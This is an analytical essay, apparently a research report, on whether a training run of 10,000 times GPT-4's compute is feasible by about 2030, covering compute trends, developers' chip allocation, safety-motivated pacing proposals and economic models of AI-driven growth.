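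It would be a mistake to conclude that compute supplied only a quarter of the progress, because researchers also use compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues build this into their model with two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

growth in A = (λ/β) × growth in E

Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is training compute and E is the compute available for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. In this model, all growth in the horizon ultimately comes from growth in compute. Adding human researchers to the model doesn't change this as long as their number grows as fast as compute.

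So compute can account for a quarter of the same progress or all of it, depending on whether one counts only the compute used in the final training run or also the compute used in the work that led to it. GPT-5 fits the wider count well, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing even though the final run was smaller.

Some methods also need scale before they work, as reasoning training seems to have done, so it is arbitrary whether to credit the method or the scale. Data causes a similar problem. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used about a tenth of the compute to match two openly documented model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a common-sense test. Its developers might have had better algorithms, but they also had about 20 times as much text from books. When a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's compute should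 include the large one's.

Inference compute can't go into the table in the same units, because users can choose a different amount for each task. For this reason, Epoch AI excludes reasoning models when it estimates training compute from test scores.

How much AI itself contributes is in dispute. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that the gains in Mythos Preview came from other factors, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. METR estimated in November that AI accounted for most of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research, but soon afterwards its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are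 compatible if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug new models, since such help could be important without having made progress faster than before.

### Tests and real work

AI progress has recently sped up most clearly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, so this pattern suggests that it caused a good part of the acceleration.

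METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

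Naam (2026) makes the sharpest criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converts scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models of September 2026. On their own internal work, OpenAI measured a horizon of only about 12 minutes and Google about 9 minutes, so the converted horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

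The comparison exaggerates the gap, because METR's 27 hours is a horizon at 50% reliability. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the fraction was under a tenth. The same ratios would reduce 27 hours to roughly two to five hours, which is still 10 to 25 times OpenAI's internal figure. Part of the remaining gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses, but much of it probably reflects how messy real work is.

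### How earlier forecasts turned out

Sevilla and Edelman expected a training run of about 1e29 FLOP in 2030, and their forecasts for that year have largely come true already. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. The coding forecast is not quite met, since about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

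None of this took close to 1e29 FLOP of training. Under Vladimir Nesov's assumptions, the largest campus of 2026 would perform less than 2e28 FLOP in a full year, and his guess for the largest training run that year is about 1/75 of 1e29. A developer can also use a great deal of inference compute on a single proof, which the size of the training run doesn't include.

One explanation is that forecasters underestimated how much capability each unit of compute would add. If so, a run 150 times larger than those of 2026 should produce a more capable model than they expected. The other explanation is that they overestimated compute's contribution, and that reinforcement learning, inference and better algorithms made up the difference. A larger run would then be only one of several ways to improve a model, and perhaps not the cheapest.

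The second explanation fits the evidence better for 2023 to 2025, when GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with much less compute. Both of the early successes are also in fields with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning is strongest. The forecasters seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people, and so expected AI to do routine office work before it proved a great theorem. Mythos Preview and Argon suggest that size became important again in 2026, which fits Epoch's 2025 prediction that developers would return to larger runs once the easy gains from reasoning training ran out.

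Forecasts of time horizons have been more accurate than that record suggests. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate could easily be far off, since its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median, but it comes from a new set of tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

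Forecasts of a slowdown have not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the tenfold annual growth would probably ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, partly offset by more investment in algorithms. It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have now reached that range, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the automation has begun.

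The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been both too high and too low. The steepest curve in *AI 2027* had models reaching a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, but METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about one hour in February 2026. Then in August, even with its most aggressive settings, the group's model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7× or more at less than 4%, but Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7× speed-up from METR's report in November.

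### What a larger run might add

Whitfill and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how much the extra compute in a 10,000× run would improve capability. They found that OpenAI's research compute and METR's time horizons both grew about 3.3× a year up to 2025. With algorithms improving 3.5× a year, effective compute grew about 11.5× a year. The square root of 11.5 is 3.4, close to the horizon's growth rate, so the horizon rose roughly with the square root of effective compute.

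The table applies this rule to a 2e29 FLOP run, 154 times as large as Nesov's guess for 2026. It starts from the current 27 hours and assumes that the run takes place at the end of 2029 and that a year has 2,000 working hours.

| What improves | Time horizon | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | About 330 hours | 2 months |
| Training compute, plus the algorithms that proportionally more experiments would find | About 4,200 hours | 2 years |
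| Everything, at the 2026 rate of tenfold a year | 27,000 hours | 13 years |

The first row is the best estimate of what the larger run itself would add. A 12-fold increase in the horizon is large, but most of the growth in the third row would have to come from other sources of progress. A developer that could afford the hardware would also have much more compute for experiments, so the second row is closer to what the whole investment might add.

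All three figures are rough. The square-root rule comes from years when reinforcement learning played a small part, and horizons have grown faster since. The gains might also level off, as they did for the largest Llama and Qwen models. Whitfill and colleagues suspect this was partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, and correcting for that raised the fit's R² from 0.91 to 0.95. The horizons also apply only to software tasks with checkable answers, and internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that models would manage only much shorter tasks in ordinary work.

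## Whether developers would put that much compute into one model

A developer with enough chips for a 10,000× run can use them in other ways, most of which earn money sooner. The size of its largest run therefore depends on how it divides its chips as well as on how many it has.

### What competes for the chips

Customers have the strongest claim on a developer's compute, because they bring in money straight away. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and $5 billion on research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI, so customers used about a quarter of its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts their share in 2025 at roughly half. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on R&D that year, according to Epoch AI, so its customers used about 40%.

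A developer that uses its hardware for a training run gives up the sales it could have made by serving customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. At that ratio, the roughly $24 billion of hardware time in a 10,000× run could bring in about $50 billion of sales instead, if there were enough demand. There seems to be enough for now, since Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year and supply only 3× to 4×. Better hardware helps a little, because the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

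Developers can't always move chips from inference to training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that these services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for those chips but may not control how they are used.

Developers use most of the compute left after serving customers for research. Before a final run, a developer tries out ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much remains for the runs that produce released models. They used press reports for OpenAI and, for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the accounts that both published when they went public in January 2026.

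| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Each percentage covers all the models a company released, so the largest single run received a smaller share. At MiniMax, one video model probably accounted for about 40% of final training. But the percentages are shares of spending, and they understate final runs' share of computation because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting. If experiments kept OpenAI's chips half as busy as final runs did, final runs would have performed about 18% of its R&D computation.

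Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what the leaders have found to work. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Reinforcement learning can be part of the same training run, but it uses chips less efficiently. The model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks, which leaves more of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle than pretraining does. If reinforcement learning kept the chips half as busy as pretraining does, a 2e29 FLOP run split evenly between the two would take 1.5 times as much chip time as pretraining alone with the same total FLOP.

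A very large model also costs more to run. If the design stays the same, the number of parameters and the arithmetic per token both grow with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 154 times the compute of Nesov's guess for 2026 would need about 12 times as much arithmetic per token. If chips improve 1.4× a year, the difference in cost would shrink to between three and four times by the end of 2029. Many customers would choose a cheaper model that was good enough, and the same hardware could train several of those. But developers can use a large model's output to train smaller ones, so a 10,000× run could pay off even if few customers ever used the model directly.

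AI 2027 forecasts that once AI does much of the research, a leading company will devote 35% of its compute to experiments, 20% to synthetic data, 5% to 10% to running the AI researchers, and about 20% each to training runs and outside customers.

### What share one run might get

Epoch's 2024 study and Nesov's projection arrive at similar power for the largest run from very different assumptions. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would have 33% of the power available to US AI data centres in 2030 and could use 80% of that for one run:

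30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

Nesov estimates that the largest training run of 2031 would use about 11 GW of a company's 40 GW, or 28%. Epoch pictured a company with a quarter as much power putting almost three times as large a share of it into one model.

The table shows how much the share matters under each forecaster's assumptions about chips and run length. Epoch assumes a run of about seven months, and Nesov assumes about three.

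| Share for one run | Epoch's company (10 GW) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Nesov's company (40 GW) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3e28 FLOP | 1,700 | 8e28 FLOP | 4,000 |
| 30% | 1e29 FLOP | 5,000 | 2.4e29 FLOP | 12,000 |
| 80% | 2.7e29 FLOP | 13,000 | 6.4e29 FLOP | 32,000 |

Epoch's company would have to commit 60% of its power to reach 2e29 FLOP. Nesov's would need 25%, or 11% if it trained for seven months. The figure for a run on 80% of the Nesov company's fleet is probably too high, because that run would have to include many older, less efficient chips.

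Epoch defended its 80% figure by arguing that a company can use new chips for training first and for serving customers later. This works best while the company is growing fast. If its computing power quadruples in a year, three-quarters of it is less than a year old, and the older quarter can serve customers while the rest is used for training. If its computing power grows only 1.4× in a year, less than a third is new. Even in a fast-growing company, an 80% share would leave very little for experiments.

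A final training run can use a large share of a developer's chips while it lasts, yet account for little of the year's compute spending. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 that year, so it would have had around 210,000 in the middle of the run. GPT-4.5 therefore used somewhere between a fifth and a half of the fleet, with 30% as a middle estimate. It accounted for only about 6% of the year's compute spending, because the run lasted about four months and the fleet kept growing.

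Nesov's 28% is therefore close to the share OpenAI seems to have used, and nobody has shown that a leading developer has put as much as 80% of its compute into one model. A company that trails its rivals may be willing to put in a larger share. xAI's Grok 4 was the largest training run in Epoch's summary, although Epoch thinks xAI probably had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025.

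*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* describes a scenario with 5 GW training systems by 2029 to 2031, at companies that spend at least $100 billion a year on compute and use half of that compute for inference. Another forecast from Epoch AI, made with the electricity research institute EPRI, puts the largest training runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. Nesov's company could supply 4 GW with 10% of its power and 16 GW with 40%.

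### Why runs last months instead of years

A developer could also reach 2e29 FLOP with fewer chips by training for longer. The trouble is that a long run has to begin early, with older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 3× a year and that chips deliver about 1.35× more computing power per dollar each year. For a developer that has to finish by a fixed date, the effective compute from a run of d years is then proportional to

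d × (3 × 1.35)^(−d)

The first d is the extra training time, and the second factor is the penalty for starting earlier. The product is largest when d is 1/ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch gives the same figure, with a range of 6 to 14 months. Developers can reduce the penalty by adding new chips during a run, but they can't easily switch to a new architecture halfway through.

The formula also shows why a developer might end a run well before nine months. With the same chips and the same finishing date, a three-month run delivers two-thirds as much effective compute as an 8.6-month one and leaves the chips free for more than five months. If AI sped up research enough that methods improved 10× a year, the best run length would fall to under five months.

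Competition between products also discourages long training runs. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024 and released it the following February. Reasoning training, which made much smaller models competitive, emerged at about the time the run ended. A longer run would have been at even greater risk of being overtaken by a new training method.

Growth in compute will slow when runs stop getting longer, perhaps to less than the 3.6× a year mentioned earlier. That figure takes out only the recent growth in training times. If longer runs supplied a third of all growth, as Epoch also estimates, removing that third from 5× on a logarithmic scale gives

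5^(2/3) ≈ 2.9

or 2.9× a year, which is within the 2.5× to 3× that Edelman expects. Starting from Nesov's guess for 2026, the 10,000× run would arrive in mid-2029 at 5× a year and around the beginning of 2031 at 2.9×.

Epoch's central estimate for reaching the limit is May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. OpenAI may still be able to train for longer, since GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days and GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165. If the largest run of 2026 lasted only three months, as Nesov assumes, extending later runs to 8.6 months would provide a one-time, nearly threefold increase in compute.

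### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller

OpenAI's earlier models each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, a training run of that size would have occupied every chip OpenAI had at the end of 2024 for two and a half months.

OpenAI had a cheaper option, because reasoning training could make a smaller model better than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new method to GPT-4.5 itself, or to something larger, because it lacked the time and the materials. Reasoning training needs many trial runs, which take longer on a larger model, and good practice tasks, which take people time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023.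 Epoch concludes that OpenAI took a smaller model and gave it as much of the new training as it could manage by August 2025. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, but Epoch is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a small one.

The evidence about GPT-4.5's training cluster also helps resolve the doubt about how much compute its training used. At the middle of Epoch's ranges, about 63,000 H100s ran for 120 days. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 2.6e26 operations, or 12 times GPT-4's compute. Even the low end of the ranges gives 1.2e26, almost twice the 6.4e25 in Epoch's model database. *Slowdown After 2028* had guessed about 3e26. The common view that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute therefore looks about right, and GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

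Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because reasoning training would need more compute as developers scaled it up. In September 2025 it therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It noted that OpenAI was still adding chips quickly, so training compute could catch up fast.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 without publishing its training compute, so outsiders cannot check the prediction directly, but it was very probably right. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. In three months of training with 8-bit numbers, less than 3% of them could have matched GPT-4.5's training compute, and a tenth could have performed about 1.1e27 operations, more than the 1e27 that GPT-5 had not reached. OpenAI may have used less, but a shortage of chips would no longer explain it.

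With GPT-5, a leading developer was willing to make its flagship model smaller because a new method gave better returns. Another such method could appear before 2030 and delay a 10,000× run. But the method behind GPT-5 also needed more compute as it matured, so it delayed larger runs rather than replacing them.

### Limits adopted for safety

A developer might also hold back because it thinks progress is dangerous. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic is among the few companies that could attempt a 10,000× run.

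*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles. The first three call for risk assessments, for testing and audits, and for evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. The fourth is a "speed limit", a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. The fifth concerns the pace of development itself. The plan would let the government block training it considered too risky, but Amodei still opposes a general pause.

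Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. These steps go somewhat beyond Anthropic's position in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as committing it to inside evaluators but making other forms of pacing depend on the whole industry.

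Waits of this length would change the date of a 10,000× run more than its size. The speed limit restricts what a finished model may do, so a company could keep installing chips and pretraining with its existing methods. If its computing power grows 4× a year, it grows by 17% in six weeks and by 26% to 41% in 60 to 90 days, so a postponed run of the same length could be that much larger. Three full waits between now and the end of 2029 would delay the run by six to nine months if all work stopped each time, and by less if some work continued. The proposal would do more to slow the search for better algorithms, especially if AI now drives much of that progress.

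The power to block training could matter much more. Someone would have to commit $200 billion to $350 billion to the cluster years before learning whether the government would allow the run. If it refused, the chips could still serve customers, but the risk would give investors another reason to fund only as much hardware as inference revenue could justify. A developer might also train in stages and seek approval for each, which would make a single very large run less likely. The effect depends heavily on what triggers a review. A limit on training compute would push developers towards methods that need less of it, while a test of what the model can do would also cover small, efficient runs.

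David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. It has some basis, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone and could easily afford audits. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared, so investors don't seem to have expected the plan to hurt it much. But the waiting period and the power to block would most constrain whichever company had the strongest model. No small company could attempt a 10,000× run anyway, so the objection is stronger against rules that also cover much smaller models.

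Others think the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and resume, slowly, only if China refused a deal. A pause that led to such an agreement would almost certainly rule out a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030.

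Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. That danger looks less immediate for runs of this size. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese developer could still catch up in capability with smaller runs and better methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

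## How automating tasks could raise economic output

Forecasts of what AI will add to output range from under 1% in ten years to economic growth of 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. Both extremes come from ordinary economic models. The low forecasts are based on what AI saves on the tasks it takes over. The high ones also include a feedback loop. If AI can do people's work, some of the extra output can pay for more AI, which produces still more output.

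### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. When a task gets cheaper, the whole economy becomes more productive by roughly the task's share of total costs times the fall in its cost. A firm that spends 2% of its budget on postage saves 1% if postage halves in price. For AI, the calculation is

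share of tasks affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

About 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of a task's full cost, so the full saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) of about 0.66% over the ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

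The multiplication is correct, but both inputs are based on early tools. A model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute might affect many more tasks and save much more on each. The table shows the effect of raising both inputs step by step, assuming labour is 57% of costs.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
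| AI helps with every exposed task | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Labour for those tasks becomes free | 19.9% | 57% | 11% |
| Labour for all remote-capable tasks becomes free | 34% | 57% | 19% |

Even the last row amounts to only about 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year over a decade. The formula can't give much more, because automating a task can save at most what the task costs.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a larger gain from the formula, but only by using a productivity boost where the formula needs a cost saving. In the study's experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in frontier models cut completion times by 8%. The study projects an average productivity boost of 175% and multiplies this by 19.9% of tasks and labour's 57% share, which comes to about 20%. But a worker who produces 175% more per hour costs 64%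 less per task, and with that figure the formula gives 7%. A calculation designed for large changes gives 8% to 12%, depending on how easily tasks can replace one another.

Economists can also dispute Acemoglu's inputs without assuming better models. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed several of these inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

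A more basic objection is that the formula leaves out research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that productivity growth could double if AI merely let more fields of science make advances by using large amounts of computing. If productivity normally grows 1% a year, doubling that rate would add about 10% to productivity in a decade. The faster growth would also continue afterwards, whereas a saving on existing tasks happens only once.

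### When tasks can't replace one another

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes, but the gain from a large change depends on how well an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarce tasks, which economists call weak links, limit output. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses, so the supply of nursing limits how many patients it can treat.

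Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, with one worker on each, and σ is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1 / (½/x₁ + ½/x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task. This is also the formula for average speed on a journey with two legs of equal length. With one worker per task, output is 1.

Suppose AI now makes the first task free and unlimited. The term ½/x₁ drops to zero and output doubles to 2, just as a traveller who could skip half the journey would double their average speed. If the first worker, now idle, moves to the second task, x₂ becomes 2 and output rises to 4.

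If AI takes over 90% of the work instead, the gains are much larger. In an economy with ten equal tasks and one worker on each, output rises tenfold when nine of the tasks become free, and 100-fold when all ten workers move to the last task.

The general rule, for an economy in which people still do a fraction f of the tasks, is that output rises by

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) if the displaced workers stay idle

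(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) if they move to the remaining tasks

| σ | Half automated, workers idle | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers idle | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1× | 2× | 1× | 10× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 2.7× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 4× | 10× | 100× |
| 0.75 | 8× | 16× | 1,000× | 10,000× |

So a great deal depends on σ, which nobody has measured well for tasks. A review of estimates for capital and labour in the United States found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. That range is probably too high for tasks, because when machines get cheaper, companies also automate more tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace than any single task is. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, use 0.3.

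AI is free and unlimited in the example, but real AI runs on chips, which cost money and are in limited supply. If AI could supply only nine times as much work as people do now, total output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. The example also leaves out the training, tools and buildings that displaced workers would need for their new jobs, and possible shortages of land, energy and materials. People might invent new tasks, which would give them work, but in a weak-link economy any new essential task could also hold back production.

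The example also has no timeline. A 100-fold rise means growth of 26% a year if it takes 20 years, but 6% a year if it takes 80.

### Jones's forecasts

AI has automated software work faster than any other kind, and software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all software free and unlimited would raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3.

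They then do the same for all cognitive work. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for work people could do remotely on a computer. If the supply of that work, which accounts for a third of GDP, became unlimited, output would rise by about 19% at a σ of 0.3 (they print 18%) and by 50% at 0.5. This is roughly how much a 10,000× run would add to output if it automated every desk job and nothing else changed.

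But displaced office workers wouldn't all stay idle. If they earned the same on average as physical workers and all moved into physical jobs, they would double that workforce. With no additional capital, the same production function then gives output gains of 48% at a σ of 0.3 and 100% at 0.5. Spread over ten years, those gains amount to 4% and 7% a year. Both rates are far higher than Acemoglu expects but well short of 30%, and growth would fall back once the change was complete.

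In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix (a table of numbers). Computers can do this almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth speeds up a lot only after the vast majority of such weak links are gone. Jones fully expects AI to keep improving fast, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses, but expects only a modest effect on growth for some time.

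To estimate how long, Jones and Tonetti looked at past automation. In their account, automation raises growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They calculate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with better machines on the tasks already automated. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a Markus' Academy summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of all past economic growth to automation. The figures are preliminary, and the two economists asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a measurement they call heroic.

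The paper then simulates the future twice. In the cautious simulation, machines gain on people by 3.6% a year, as they have in US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the fast simulation, machines everywhere gain 9.5% a year, as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income can't literally happen, but the result means growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

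The two simulations differ because research is also made of tasks. Automating them produces new ideas, which make further automation possible. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with a single number. If it is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. It is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the cautious one, but a modest error in measuring the past could mean that the cautious figure should also be above 1. Even at 0.95, growth would reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

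Their critics mostly accept the weak-links argument but dispute how fast automation will come. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about bottlenecks explains most of the gap between the views of economists and AI researchers. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios discussed there.

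### When output can buy more workers

For most of history, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, some of which produced more food, so growth accelerated. This feedback stopped around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do people's work, higher output could again expand the workforce, this time by providing more chips. The workforce could then grow much faster than it did before, because a company can install a chip more quickly than a family can raise a child.

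In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine this argument and nine objections to it. They call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in a single year. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Erdil and Besiroglu's strongest argument is that AI workers could make economic growth accelerate. An economy that doubles its factories, machines and workers can roughly double its output. It also has twice the resources for research, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. This doesn't make growth accelerate today because investment can't double the number of human workers, but it could double the number of AI workers. New ideas do get harder to find, which Erdil and Besiroglu account for using an estimate from US data. They find that growth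 still accelerates as long as doubling all the physical inputs, with no new ideas, raises output by at least 60%.

A second argument needs no new ideas at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, simply building more of them gives fast growth. For growth above 30%, the cost of adding one AI worker has to satisfy

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu take a rough estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, they put the cost of that much computing at about $15,000. An economy that saved 20% of its output would then pass the test, and many do.

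The $15,000 looks too low. It is closer to the price of running the chips for a year than to the price of buying them, and it is based on a speed that Nvidia's H100 reaches only on a special kind of calculation. If an H100 costs $30,000 and runs at its ordinary 8-bit speed with 40% utilisation, the chips cost about $37,500 per worker, and the required saving rate rises to 38%. But computing per dollar grows about 1.4 times each year, which would bring the rate back to about 19% after three years. Chips also wear out, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the required saving would double if 30% had to be replaced each year.

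The brain is only a stand-in for what an AI worker would need, so the estimate is worth checking directly against the model a 10,000× run would produce. Under the 20-token rule, that model would have 41 trillion parameters and perform about 8e13 operations per token. At 1e15 operations a second, it would write 12 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone talks. That budget is therefore about right for a model of this size, provided that the model can do the job without thinking at great length first.

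Their third argument is the 100-fold gain in their paper's ten-task example. It is a one-time gain, but an economy growing 30% a year would take almost 18 years to achieve it.

### How GATE connects compute to growth

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model from Epoch AI, combines these mechanisms with the economics of training runs. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. Some of this compute goes to training, which lets AI do more tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. These workers raise output, part of which is reinvested in chips and research.

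The link from training to tasks is a simple assumption. GATE sets a level of effective compute, T, at which AI can do every task in the economy. It also sets a "FLOP gap", G, the number of factors of ten between the point where AI starts taking over more tasks and T. Leaving aside the tasks AI already does, the share that a model trained with compute C can do is

1 − log₁₀(T/C) / G

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore automates the same additional share of tasks. The table applies this rule to a 2e29 FLOP run. The values of T and G are illustrations, not GATE's defaults, and count compute in terms of 2026 methods. The last column assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year for three years.

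| Compute for full automation (T) | FLOP gap (G) | 2e29 run, 2026 methods | 2e29 run, better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e31 | 4 | 58% | 93% |
| 1e33 | 6 | 38% | 62% |
| 1e35 | 8 | 29% | 47% |
| 1e35 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

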